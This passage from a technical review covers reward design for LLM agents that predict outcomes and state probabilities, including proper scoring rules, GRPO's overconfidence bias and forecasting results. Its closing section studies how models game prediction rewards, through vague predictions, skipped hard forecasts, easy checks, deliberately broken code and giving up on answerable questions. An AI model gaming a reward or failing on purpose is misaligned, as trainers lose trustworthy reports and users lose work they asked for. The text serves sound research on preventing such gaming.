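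The embedding matcher measures only how close a sentence is to the real list, so a vague sentence that names no objects is probably too far away to pass. This protection depends on the threshold. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* warns that a threshold above about 0.5 encourages generic descriptions, while one below 0.1 nearly requires an exact match.

The graded judge may have done worse on ALFWorld because GRPO magnifies small differences in score. Suppose all eight predictions are vague, and the judge gives one of them 0.6 and the others 0.5. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the 0.6 prediction gets an advantage of +2.65. A yes-or-no judge that rejected all eight would produce no update. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and on τ²-Bench the graded judge scored slightly higher than the yes-or-no judge, though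 by less than the spread between runs.

These results also don't show that every judge fails. VAGEN's judge checked short statements about positions against a simulator's true state, which leaves less room for vagueness than comparing two open-ended descriptions.

Using embeddings for tool replies as well reduced the τ²-Bench score from 38.8 to 34.7. Changing the embedding model had a smaller effect, with two alternatives scoring 38.5 and 37.0.

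A matcher's scores can rise without the predictions improving, so the researchers had two annotators judge a sample of the predictions. The annotators did not know which model had written each prediction, and accepted it only if it contained everything critical to the task.

| Share of predictions accepted | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after | τ²-Bench, before | τ²-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
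| By the matcher | 16.8% | 76.2% | 18.9% | 73.8% |
| By the annotators | 11.0% | 67.0% | 13.0% | 61.0% |

The annotators were stricter, but they saw almost as large an improvement. This is good evidence that the model learned to predict, not just to score well with the embedding model.

Predicting the next observation may still not be the best training task. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that an observation contains whatever the environment reveals, which may not be what the agent needs for its decision. In its alternative, the agent first writes down its beliefs about the environment and the open questions that could change its next action, and the training targets address those beliefs and questions. This method beat next-observation training by up to 6.3 percentage points in one environment and up to 6.2 in the other.

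### A separate model of the environment

RWML trains the same model that will later act. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model only to predict. They trained it first on worked examples and then with GRPO, using rewards that a program computes.

In their text games, each state is a structured list of objects and properties, so the matcher can require an exact match. A prediction earns 1 if it correctly gives the next state, the game's reward and whether the game is over.

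| Model | Action changes nothing | Action changes something | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After rewards for exact matches | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| After rewards with partial credit | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small model nearly matched GPT-4 overall, but mainly by recognizing when an action would change nothing. Those cases account for about 85% of the improvement from exact-match rewards. When an action did change something, the model was still wrong two times out of three.

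For web pages, the model predicts which items on the page will change, and the reward is an F1 score that counts only exact matches. Training raised the average score from 50% to 65%.

Wu and colleagues then used this model to help a web agent choose actions. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, proposed 20 actions, and the small model predicted the result of each of the three most frequent. DeepSeek-V3 scored the predicted results, and the agent took the action with the best score. It completed 14.3% of its tasks, compared with 12.1% when the predictions came from the version with only supervised training. Better predictions helped somewhat, but the experiment didn't test an agent without a prediction model, so it doesn't show how much prediction helps overall.

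With this design, a user can replace the acting model and keep the predictor, and can read each prediction before the agent acts. It requires extra computation at every step. A single model can also do this kind of planning. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, had a model predict the result of every available move in simple games, but rewarded it only for winning.

### What fixing the action achieves

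In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent that forecasts the results of the actions it chooses. Before each command, the agent writes whether it expects the check to pass or fail and whether it trusts that forecast. A program reads the real result from the test output. The largest model's share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69% during training.

That rise may have happened because the agent became better at forecasting, or because it started to run checks with more obvious results, such as repeating a test that had just passed. We can't tell which from the hit rate alone. RWML's accuracy figures don't have this problem, because the model did not choose the actions in the test examples.

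The full version of ANTE gives the agent an incentive to choose predictable checks, because when a trusted forecast proves correct, training also raises the probability of the command that went with it. Ge and colleagues tested a version without this incentive. It still learned to forecast from real results, but its commands earned credit only for completing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, this version solved 54.2%, compared with 51.0% for an agent that made no forecasts and 57.2% for the full version. About half of the gain therefore didn't depend on rewarding predictable commands. The other half could come from easier checks or from the more detailed credit that the full version gives the agent for each step.

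This comparison shows that a trainer can remove the incentive without a separate stage by keeping credit for the prediction away from the action. PaW does this by applying its prediction loss only to the words of the observation, which come after the action.

Fixing the action stops the model from picking easy cases, but the data can still contain many of them, so the trainer has to make sure that they don't dominate. In the runs that Qwen2.5-7B collected for RWML, 43% of the actions were invalid, and an invalid action usually gets a predictable reply. When the researchers skipped the step that removes easy examples, ALFWorld success fell to 2.9%. With scripted runs that contained only valid actions, skipping the same step lowered success much less, from 26.5% to 22.0% on familiar tasks. *RLVR-World* had a similar imbalance, with more than 85% of its training examples showing no change, and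 its trainers also removed many of them.

RWML's results do not measure calibration. The model states one expected observation without a probability, and a threshold reward does not reward it for reporting its uncertainty. In the paper's τ²-Bench example, the trained model considered several replies the customer might give and then predicted one. The score did not depend on the probability it assigned to that reply.

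It is also unclear whether the agent still states predictions when it acts. During task training, the agent is prompted to reason and then act, and the reward depends only on success. The paper gives some encouraging examples, such as an agent that reasons that a knife is most likely to be on a countertop and goes there first. But it does not measure how often the acting agent's reasoning contains a prediction, or whether those predictions come true.

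## Scoring stated probabilities and the effect on calibration

Suppose a customer-service agent offers a refund. Customers in this situation accept it 55% of the time and ask for a replacement 45% of the time. The agent scores 1 for predicting the right reply and 0 for the wrong one. If it predicts acceptance at random in 55% of cases and a replacement request in the rest, it scores 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 on average. The best policy is to always predict acceptance, which scores 0.55 on average, and the agent gains nothing by adding that it is unsure.

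RWML's threshold reward has this property, and so does any reward that only checks whether an answer is right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that such a reward does not depend on the model's confidence. A confident mistake therefore gets the same reward as a tentative one. Training can also destroy information about the odds. Before training, a model might predict A in 55 of 100 samples, and a user could estimate the odds from that count. After enough training, the model would predict A in all 100.

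An agent is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A reward can train calibration only if it depends on the probability the agent states.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Some scores that use the stated probability reward a model for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose the coding agent has finished its patch and must state the chance that all 40 tests pass. Its best estimate is 70%. A simple matcher codes the outcome as 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and penalizes the agent by the absolute difference between its stated probability and the outcome. If the agent states 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it states 100%, its expected penalty falls to 0.30.

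Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true estimate. The Brier score achieves this by squaring the difference. If p is the agent's estimate and q is the probability it states,

expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Lower scores are better. The agent can't change p(1 − p) by stating a different number, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. The agent therefore gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes, and a misstatement raises the expected score by the square of the difference.

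The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened:

expected log score = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q. It is negative when q is below p, zero when they are equal, and positive when q is above p, so the expected score is again lowest when the agent is honest.

For an agent whose true estimate is 70%, the expected penalties are:

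| Stated chance that all tests pass | Plain difference | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The log score and the Brier score differ most when the stated probability is near 0% or 100%. The log score's penalty is infinite if an event happens after the agent gave it a probability of 0%. An infinite penalty would make training unstable, so trainers usually cap it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) caps it by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, and shows that the capped score is no longer strictly proper. If the true chance of a pass is 99.95%, the agent does slightly better by stating 100% than by stating 99.95%, because a pass scores slightly higher and the penalty for a failure is the same. The Brier score needs no cap because it never exceeds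 1 for a yes-or-no event.

### Adding a Brier score to the correctness reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of how uncertain it is, and states its confidence q that the answer is right. If C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

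reward = C − (q − C)²

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

Their main theorem shows that, for any given answer, the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right, and that among honestly labelled answers, expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. Both results follow from the expected reward, which simplifies to p² − (q − p)², where p is the true chance of being right and q is the stated chance. If the coding agent can choose between a patch with an 80% chance of passing and one with a 60% chance, stating the true chance gives an expected reward of 0.64 for the better patch and 0.36 for the worse one. Stating 90% for the worse patch lowers its expected reward to 0.27.

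The theorem requires a bounded score. If the unbounded log score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) interprets the RLCR reward in terms of users who accept an answer only if the model's confidence reaches their own threshold t. A user gains 1 − t by accepting a right answer and loses t by accepting a wrong one. The RLCR reward is exactly twice the average net gain across all thresholds from 0 to 1, so it accounts for both cautious and bold users.

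Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the answer was often uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including some on mathematics and science. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size.

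| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because more of the model's answers were right. The trained model's accuracy and calibration error add up to about 1, both on HotpotQA and elsewhere, as they would if it stated nearly 100% confidence every time.

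RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, it halved the untrained model's error to 0.21, which is still large. Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Calibration and accuracy results were similar after training on 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with correctness training, and on other tasks it was 0.25 and 0.49. Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was slightly lower with RLCR (50.9% against 52.5%).

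The written analysis of uncertainty contributed much less than the reward:

| Model and prompt | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness training, no analysis | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness training, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Both RLCR rows come from a model that wrote the analysis during training. The comparison therefore shows that the model mostly didn't need the analysis after training, but not that it could have learned equally well without it. The model writes the analysis after its answer, so the analysis can affect the stated confidence but not the answer.

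In these trivia and mathematics experiments, the model predicts whether its own answer matches an answer key, and no environment changes in response to its actions. The reward would work the same way for a coding agent that predicts whether its patch will pass its tests, but these results are only indirect evidence about that case.

A proper score also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to be calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that RLCR's theorem describes the best possible policy, not the one that training finds. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a failed attempt to calibrate Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with an RLCR-style reward. After 437 steps, average confidence was still between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied from 69% to 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned. The paper's own method, supervised fine-tuning from the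 same starting point, reached a calibration error of 0.031.

The shape of the Brier score may be part of the reason. Stating 92% when the true chance is 75% lowers the expected reward by only 0.17², or about 0.03. With 92% stated, a right answer earns about 1.84 more reward than a wrong one. Differences in correctness between attempts could easily obscure such a small penalty for overconfidence.

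### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach the right answer by a faulty argument, and RLCR rewards high confidence in that case too. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is correct, and subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

- if the answer is right, a weight times (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²
- if the answer is wrong, a weight times (reasoning confidence)²

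A model that gets the right answer with 90% confidence, after reasoning to which it gave only 50%, pays 0.16 times the weight.

Lee and Lee trained several models on mathematics with RL-ARC and compared the method with RLCR on six sets of other questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC's calibration error on those questions was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and its accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 46.0%. With Qwen3-8B, the error was 0.17 instead of 0.22, and accuracy was again slightly higher. On mathematics, RLCR lost some accuracy relative to training on correctness alone. RL-ARC recovered most of that loss with Qwen2.5-7B, but only about a fifth of a smaller loss with Qwen3-8B.

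The combined reward is not a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right and both weights are 1, the expected reward is highest when the model states 58% for the answer and 40% for the reasoning. With smaller weights, the optimal stated confidence in the answer moves closer to 70% but stays below it. Rewarding understatement can improve measured calibration in models that tend to be overconfident, even though stating their actual confidence doesn't maximize the expected reward.

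Testing the two penalties separately complicates this explanation. The penalty on wrong answers reduced the error to 0.15, while the penalty on right answers left it at 0.21. With only the penalty on wrong answers, the model would score best by always stating zero confidence in the reasoning and honest confidence in the answer. The improvement must therefore come from how the model learns, perhaps because training it to write a lower number in the reasoning also makes it write a lower number for the answer.

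RL-ARC grades only the final answer during training, not the reasoning. Lee and Lee used a separate language model to judge the reasoning after training and found that the trained model's confidence in its reasoning had become much better calibrated, although they warn that the judge makes mistakes.

### Several answers with probabilities

The customer in the opening example has two likely replies, but a single answer with a confidence can describe only one. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers with a probability for each. The reward is the number of correct answers listed minus the average Brier score across the listed answers. For the customer's reply, an agent that lists A at 55% and B at 45% receives an average reward of 0.75, while listing A at 100% and B at 0% gives 0.55.

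Qwen3-8B was trained to give three answers on each of three tasks: medical diagnosis in which several conditions may fit the symptoms, HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and writing short Python programs that have to pass tests. The table shows the calibration error for the model's top answer.

| Training | Diagnosis | HotpotQA | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
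| One answer, with Brier score | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, with Brier scores | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

On HotpotQA, the model's calibration was much worse when it gave three answers instead of one. It strongly tended to make its probabilities add up to 100%, but the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so it should have left most of the probability unassigned. The reward favours this in principle, but the model never learned to do it in training.

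The Python results matter most for a coding agent, and they are the weakest. RLCR with one answer barely improved calibration on Python, and even the best version had a calibration error of 0.37. However, listing three programs raised the success rate of the top one from 27% to 48%. For diagnosis, listing three answers lowered the accuracy of the top one from 55% to 43%, although the three together covered more of the plausible conditions.

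### Overconfidence when outcomes are random

A customer's reply or the result of a laboratory experiment can vary under what look like the same conditions, unlike the answer to a trivia question, where any uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model the odds of such variable outcomes. They found that standard GRPO makes the model extremely overconfident, even with a proper scoring rule as the reward.

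Their first experiment used a toy model and 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own chance of a "yes", and the model chose a probability from 1% to 99%. With the log score as the reward, the model trained with GRPO ended up giving 99% in every category where "yes" was more likely than "no", and 1% in all the others. The model trained with PPO learned the true rate for each category.

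They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on data from real experiments in which biologists reduced the activity of one gene at a time in human cells. The model had to state the probability that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity.

| Algorithm | Simulated questions, calibration error | Gene experiments, calibration error | Gene experiments, accuracy |
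|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below 50%, so a trainer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

GRPO weakens the Brier score's penalty for overconfidence because its advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the tests depend on an unreliable network connection, so the same patch passes 70% of the time. The model samples forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90% for this patch, and the reward is minus the Brier score. If the tests pass, the three rewards are close together (−0.09, −0.04 and −0.01). If they fail, the rewards are much further apart (−0.49, −0.64 and −0.81), because the Brier score penalizes overconfident forecasts heavily when the tests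 fail. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both cases on the same scale, which removes most of that extra penalty.

| Forecast | Average advantage, mean subtracted only | Average advantage, also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.017 | −0.56 |
| 80% | +0.007 | +0.16 |
| 90% | −0.023 | +0.40 |

Training favours the honest forecast with subtraction alone, but it favours 90% when the division is added. As the model's forecasts move upwards, the difference in spread between the two cases and the push towards overconfidence both grow.

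Bereket and Leskovec fixed the problem by leaving out the division. They prove that subtracting the group's mean changes the size of the expected advantage but not its direction. Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to events with more than two outcomes and derive the probabilities at which the standard version actually aims when groups are large. It divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the unreliable tests, this gives

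(0.7 / 0.033) / (0.7 / 0.033 + 0.3 / 0.131) ≈ 0.90

so standard GRPO pushes the agent towards stating 90% for an event with a 70% chance. With several outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on the spreads.

### Training on real events

*AlphaBet* is the most thorough recent test on real events. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The events all took place after the model's release, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. For each question, the agent made forecasts as of several dates before the outcome was known. Each time, it could search a news archive that ended on the forecast date, read articles and run calculations before giving a probability for every option. The reward was the negative Brier score minus small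 penalties for badly formatted output, and training used GRPO without the division.

The test covered 230 later events. With several options per question, the Brier score adds up the squared errors across the options, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Top option correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 |
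| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 0.624 |

Training made the model perform as well as a much stronger one. It also helped on a second benchmark, where the Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the event. The trained model still did much worse than the crowd. Its log score was worse by 0.40 on average, so it typically gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did.

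An agent like this can improve by finding better evidence or by turning the same evidence into better probabilities. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the agent had collected before and after training, and had different models forecast from each collection without searching. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's when both used the same articles. Giving the same model the articles collected after training improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the agent's improvement came from assigning better probabilities. The trained model did better by 0.035 even with no articles, which suggests that part of what it learned was better default probabilities for questions it has little information about.

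This study also confirms the problem with GRPO's division on real events. Ye and colleagues compared two runs that used the log score as the reward and differed only in whether they included the division. After 39 steps, the Brier score was 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it, which is worse than the untrained model's 0.731. The two runs did not differ significantly in accuracy. The gap was similar with the Brier score as the reward (0.673 without the division and 0.763 with it), but by a rough calculation about half of it came from badly formatted answers, which were far more common with the division.

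Other studies report gains from training on real outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent forecasts events that are still undecided, so the answers cannot leak, and is rewarded once the outcomes are known. Its forecasts generally improved over eight days of training.

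The Brier score is enough of a reward when the options are given, as on Polymarket, because the model has to divide its probability among them. Adding a correctness term helps when the model has to come up with the answer itself. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared the Brier score alone with this combined reward on such questions. The combined reward led to higher accuracy with an equally good Brier score. The model trained on it made low-confidence guesses on hard questions and answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

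Each real event also happens only once, but a proper score rewards honest odds on average over many events. If a trainer reuses the same question often enough, the model can memorize its outcome, and the best forecast for that question becomes 0% or 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes forecasts drifting towards the extremes after long training on outcomes, and memorization may be one reason. The paper suggests stopping training early. GRPO's division could produce the same drift without memorization, so a trainer would have to check for both.

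### What calibration shows about beliefs

Good calibration is evidence that a model's stated probabilities match how often things happen across many cases. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that it reveals little about any single forecast. If half of all patches pass their tests, an agent that states 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't tell a good patch from a bad one. Its Brier score would be 0.25, and it could lower that only by giving higher probabilities to the patches that pass than to those that fail. A trainer should therefore report the calibration error together with either the Brier score or a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

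Calibration can also improve without any change in what the model knows. A model that is right 70% of the time when it states 93% could become better calibrated in that range just by learning to write 70% instead. The survey calls for comparisons between training with a proper score and adding an external correction, with equal data and computing power. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with separate confidence models. The separate models came close to RLCR's calibration on familiar tasks, and some matched it there after mathematics training, but RLCR was better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

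In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) sought a more direct measure of a model's confidence by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict from its internal activity whether its forecast would turn out right. For an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to forecast with reinforcement learning, the probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. But the two were equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, so the probe may only have learned to correct the model's overstated confidence.

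The evidence of unstated knowledge is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, which had no forecasting training in this study. If we pick one right and one wrong forecast at random, the probe gives the right one the higher confidence 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated confidence. Adjusting the stated numbers without changing their order could not close that gap, so the model contained some information about whether a forecast was right that its stated confidence did not reflect.

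A stated probability can be well calibrated even if the written reasoning did not produce it, as Bereket and Leskovec warn about their own calibrated models. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a 32-billion-parameter forecaster relied on its written reasoning by leaving its thinking text empty and making it answer immediately. It stated nearly the same confidence as it did after reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90), and it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, they removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 23% of the cases where this clearly changed the forecast, the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt.

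## How models can game a prediction reward

A coding agent can raise its prediction reward without getting better at predicting. It can write "some tests will pass", which is nearly always true. It can leave out predictions it is unsure of, run only checks with obvious results, or break the code and predict that every test will fail. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, so a trick that the model uses a few times by chance can become a habit without any intention to cheat.

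### Predictions that are hard to get wrong

If the matcher gives 1 for a true prediction and 0 for a false one, the expected reward is the chance that the prediction is true. Widening a prediction can only raise that chance. The agent might put the chance that exactly 38 tests will pass at 20%, that 35 to 40 will pass at 70%, and that at least one will pass at 99%. The last prediction has the highest expected reward even though it is the least useful. Smith's agent could have got every prediction right by stating a range that covers every possible score.

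Wang and colleagues saw a related habit develop in FrozenLake. Early in training, the agent described nearby holes and where its moves would take it, but late in training it often wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift", where the gift marks the goal. In one of their examples, the agent wrote this when the goal was above and to the right of the player.

The sentence is generic, but it makes a definite claim that is false unless the agent reaches the goal. Under the judge's written rules, it should earn a reward only in winning turns. But Wang and colleagues report that such stock sentences reliably satisfied the judge, so the small model they used may have applied its instructions too leniently. They noticed the habit most in agents trained with Bi-Level GAE, which makes sense because a method that assigns credit more precisely also trains the agent more efficiently to write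 what the judge will accept.

Uniform wording alone is weak evidence of gaming, because the agents' responses became shorter and more alike with or without the prediction reward. A program can also still check a templated prediction such as "I will move forward-left to reach the pot", because it names a direction.

Besides the F1 matcher, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for repetition. A program tracks the agent's most frequent sentences and subtracts 0.1 from the reward if a new response matches one of them and has an F1 score below 0.7. Common sentences that happen to be true are therefore not penalized. But the penalty is small. With the usual F1 weight of 0.5, a stock sentence with an F1 of 0.6 earns 0.3 and keeps 0.2 after the penalty. Wang and colleagues give no results with and without these measures, so it's unclear how much they help. They also suggest filtering out responses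 that fail basic checks, such as those that mention no valid action, before assigning any reward.

When the possible outcomes can be listed, a proper scoring rule removes the advantage of vagueness. We can read "35 to 40" as an equal probability for each of six results, and "0 to 40" as the same for 41. Under the multi-option Brier score, where lower is better, the agent in the example expects 0.93 for "35 to 40", 0.98 for "0 to 40" and 1.60 for "exactly 38". Being either vaguer or more precise than its beliefs worsens its expected score. Stating its full set of probabilities would score at least as well as any of these predictions. A customer's possible replies can't be listed, so the trainer still depends on a matcher that rejects vague text, as RWML's embedding threshold probably did.

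### Easy predictions and missing ones

An agent can also make precise predictions only about what it already knows. VAGEN's yes-or-no judge for Sokoban could accept a prediction that gave a single correct relation, so an agent that was sure where the player would end up relative to the box could state only that and leave out the target.

The F1 score discourages an agent from stating only the facts it is surest of, because recall falls with every true fact it leaves out. Suppose the next state has three facts, and the agent is 95% sure of one and 60% sure of each of the others. Stating only the first gives an expected F1 of 0.48, while stating all three gives 0.72. In general, adding a fact raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current expected F1. This means the agent gains by stating any fact that is more likely true than false, but it can also gain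 from guesses that are probably wrong, such as a 30% guess when the expected F1 is below 0.6.

When the score is purely a penalty, like the Brier score, and a missing forecast receives no penalty, the agent does better by omitting any forecast it isn't certain of. VAGEN discourages such omissions with its format reward, which is worth as much per turn as a correct prediction. A trainer could also treat a missing forecast as a forecast of 50%, which always receives a penalty of 0.25. The penalty for an honest forecast is never higher than that on average.

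The most direct way to keep a model from skipping hard predictions is to have the environment set the questions, as *WMLLM* and Ye and colleagues do. Both systems work in training, but neither study compared this approach with letting the agent choose the questions, so its benefit in preventing omission is only inferred.

If the agent chooses what to predict, the trainer can score it relative to a baseline forecast from another model. The reward is the baseline's Brier score minus the agent's. When the true chance is p and the agent predicts p while the baseline predicts b, the expected reward is (p − b)². The agent gains nothing by giving a test a 99% chance of passing if the baseline also gives it 99%. If the baseline predicts 50% and the agent correctly predicts 80%, the agent gains 0.09 on average.

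The baseline has to take the agent's action into account. Suppose it gives the patch a 90% chance of passing without seeing it. The agent can then break the code, predict failure and gain 0.81. A baseline model that reads the broken patch will also predict failure, so the agent gains nothing. In GRPO, subtracting the same baseline from every attempt in a group has no effect, because the algorithm already subtracts the group's mean. The baseline matters only when attempts in the same group involve different actions or questions.

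No one appears to have tested this kind of score for language agents. The closest test is RWML's removal of easy examples, which had a large effect on ALFWorld.

### Failing on purpose

An agent that can't reliably succeed can usually fail reliably. Suppose it earns 1 if its patch passes all the tests, minus k times the Brier penalty on its stated chance of success. If its true chance is p and it states p,

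expected reward = p − k × p(1 − p)

A model can also submit a patch that cannot work and state a 0% chance of success, which gets a reward of exactly 0. When k is 1, as in RLCR, an honest attempt with success probability p has an expected reward of p², so it is always at least as good as the sure failure. When k is 2, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative if p is below 50%. For any k above 1, the sure failure gets a higher expected reward when p is below 1 − 1/k.

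| True chance of success | Expected reward, k = 1 | Expected reward, k = 2 | Brier penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.04 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| 40% | +0.16 | −0.08 | −0.24 |
| 60% | +0.36 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| 80% | +0.64 | +0.48 | −0.16 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do learn to fail in this way. They used several rewards to train Qwen 2.5 3B to answer questions and state its confidence. The questions came from two mathematics sets, BigMath and the harder DeepMath, and from HotpotQA. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two documents from each question, leaving both relevant documents in the easy questions, one in the medium questions and none in the hard ones.

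The table shows the percentage of right answers. The last three columns are for the modified HotpotQA.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 1 | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 2 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
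| Correctness and log score, k = 1 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness and log score, k = 0.19 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On DeepMath, the Brier score with k = 2 and the log score with k = 1 reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on easy questions. On the modified HotpotQA, the Brier score with k = 2 reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model gave up mainly when it was unlikely to be right. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

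The formula doesn't explain why accuracy on hard BigMath questions barely changed with k = 2, even though the model's success rate on them was well below 50%. This may be because the model could answer about two thirds of BigMath questions overall, so training mostly rewarded the habit of trying. It could answer less than half of the questions in DeepMath and in the modified HotpotQA. On the original HotpotQA, where it was also right about two thirds of the time, k = 2 again did little harm. This pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from one model on four question sets.

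Tan and colleagues also trained two other small models, which didn't always game the reward. On the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 3 4B declined to answer 53% of the hard questions with k = 2, compared with 6% after training on correctness alone. But on DeepMath, the same model didn't give up with either the Brier score at k = 2 or the log score at k = 1. Gemma 4 E2B lost no accuracy on the modified HotpotQA with the log score at k = 1.

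If both relevant documents are missing, a user may prefer "Unknown" to a guess, but Tan and colleagues count it as wrong because the answer key doesn't include that option. However, the model trained with k = 2 also lost accuracy on easy questions, which still had every relevant document, and that loss doesn't benefit the user.

Even with k = 1, a model gains little by attempting a very hard question. With a 10% chance of success, the expected reward is 0.01, compared with 0.10 for correctness alone. Qwen 3 4B declined 27% of the hard questions before training and still declined 25% after training with k = 1. Its accuracy on these questions was then 18.9%, compared with 21.3% after training on correctness alone.

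This experiment tested only questions with an answer key, not agents. A coding agent with the same reward would have the same incentive, and it could fail just as easily by deleting a function.

### Rewards that make effort worthwhile

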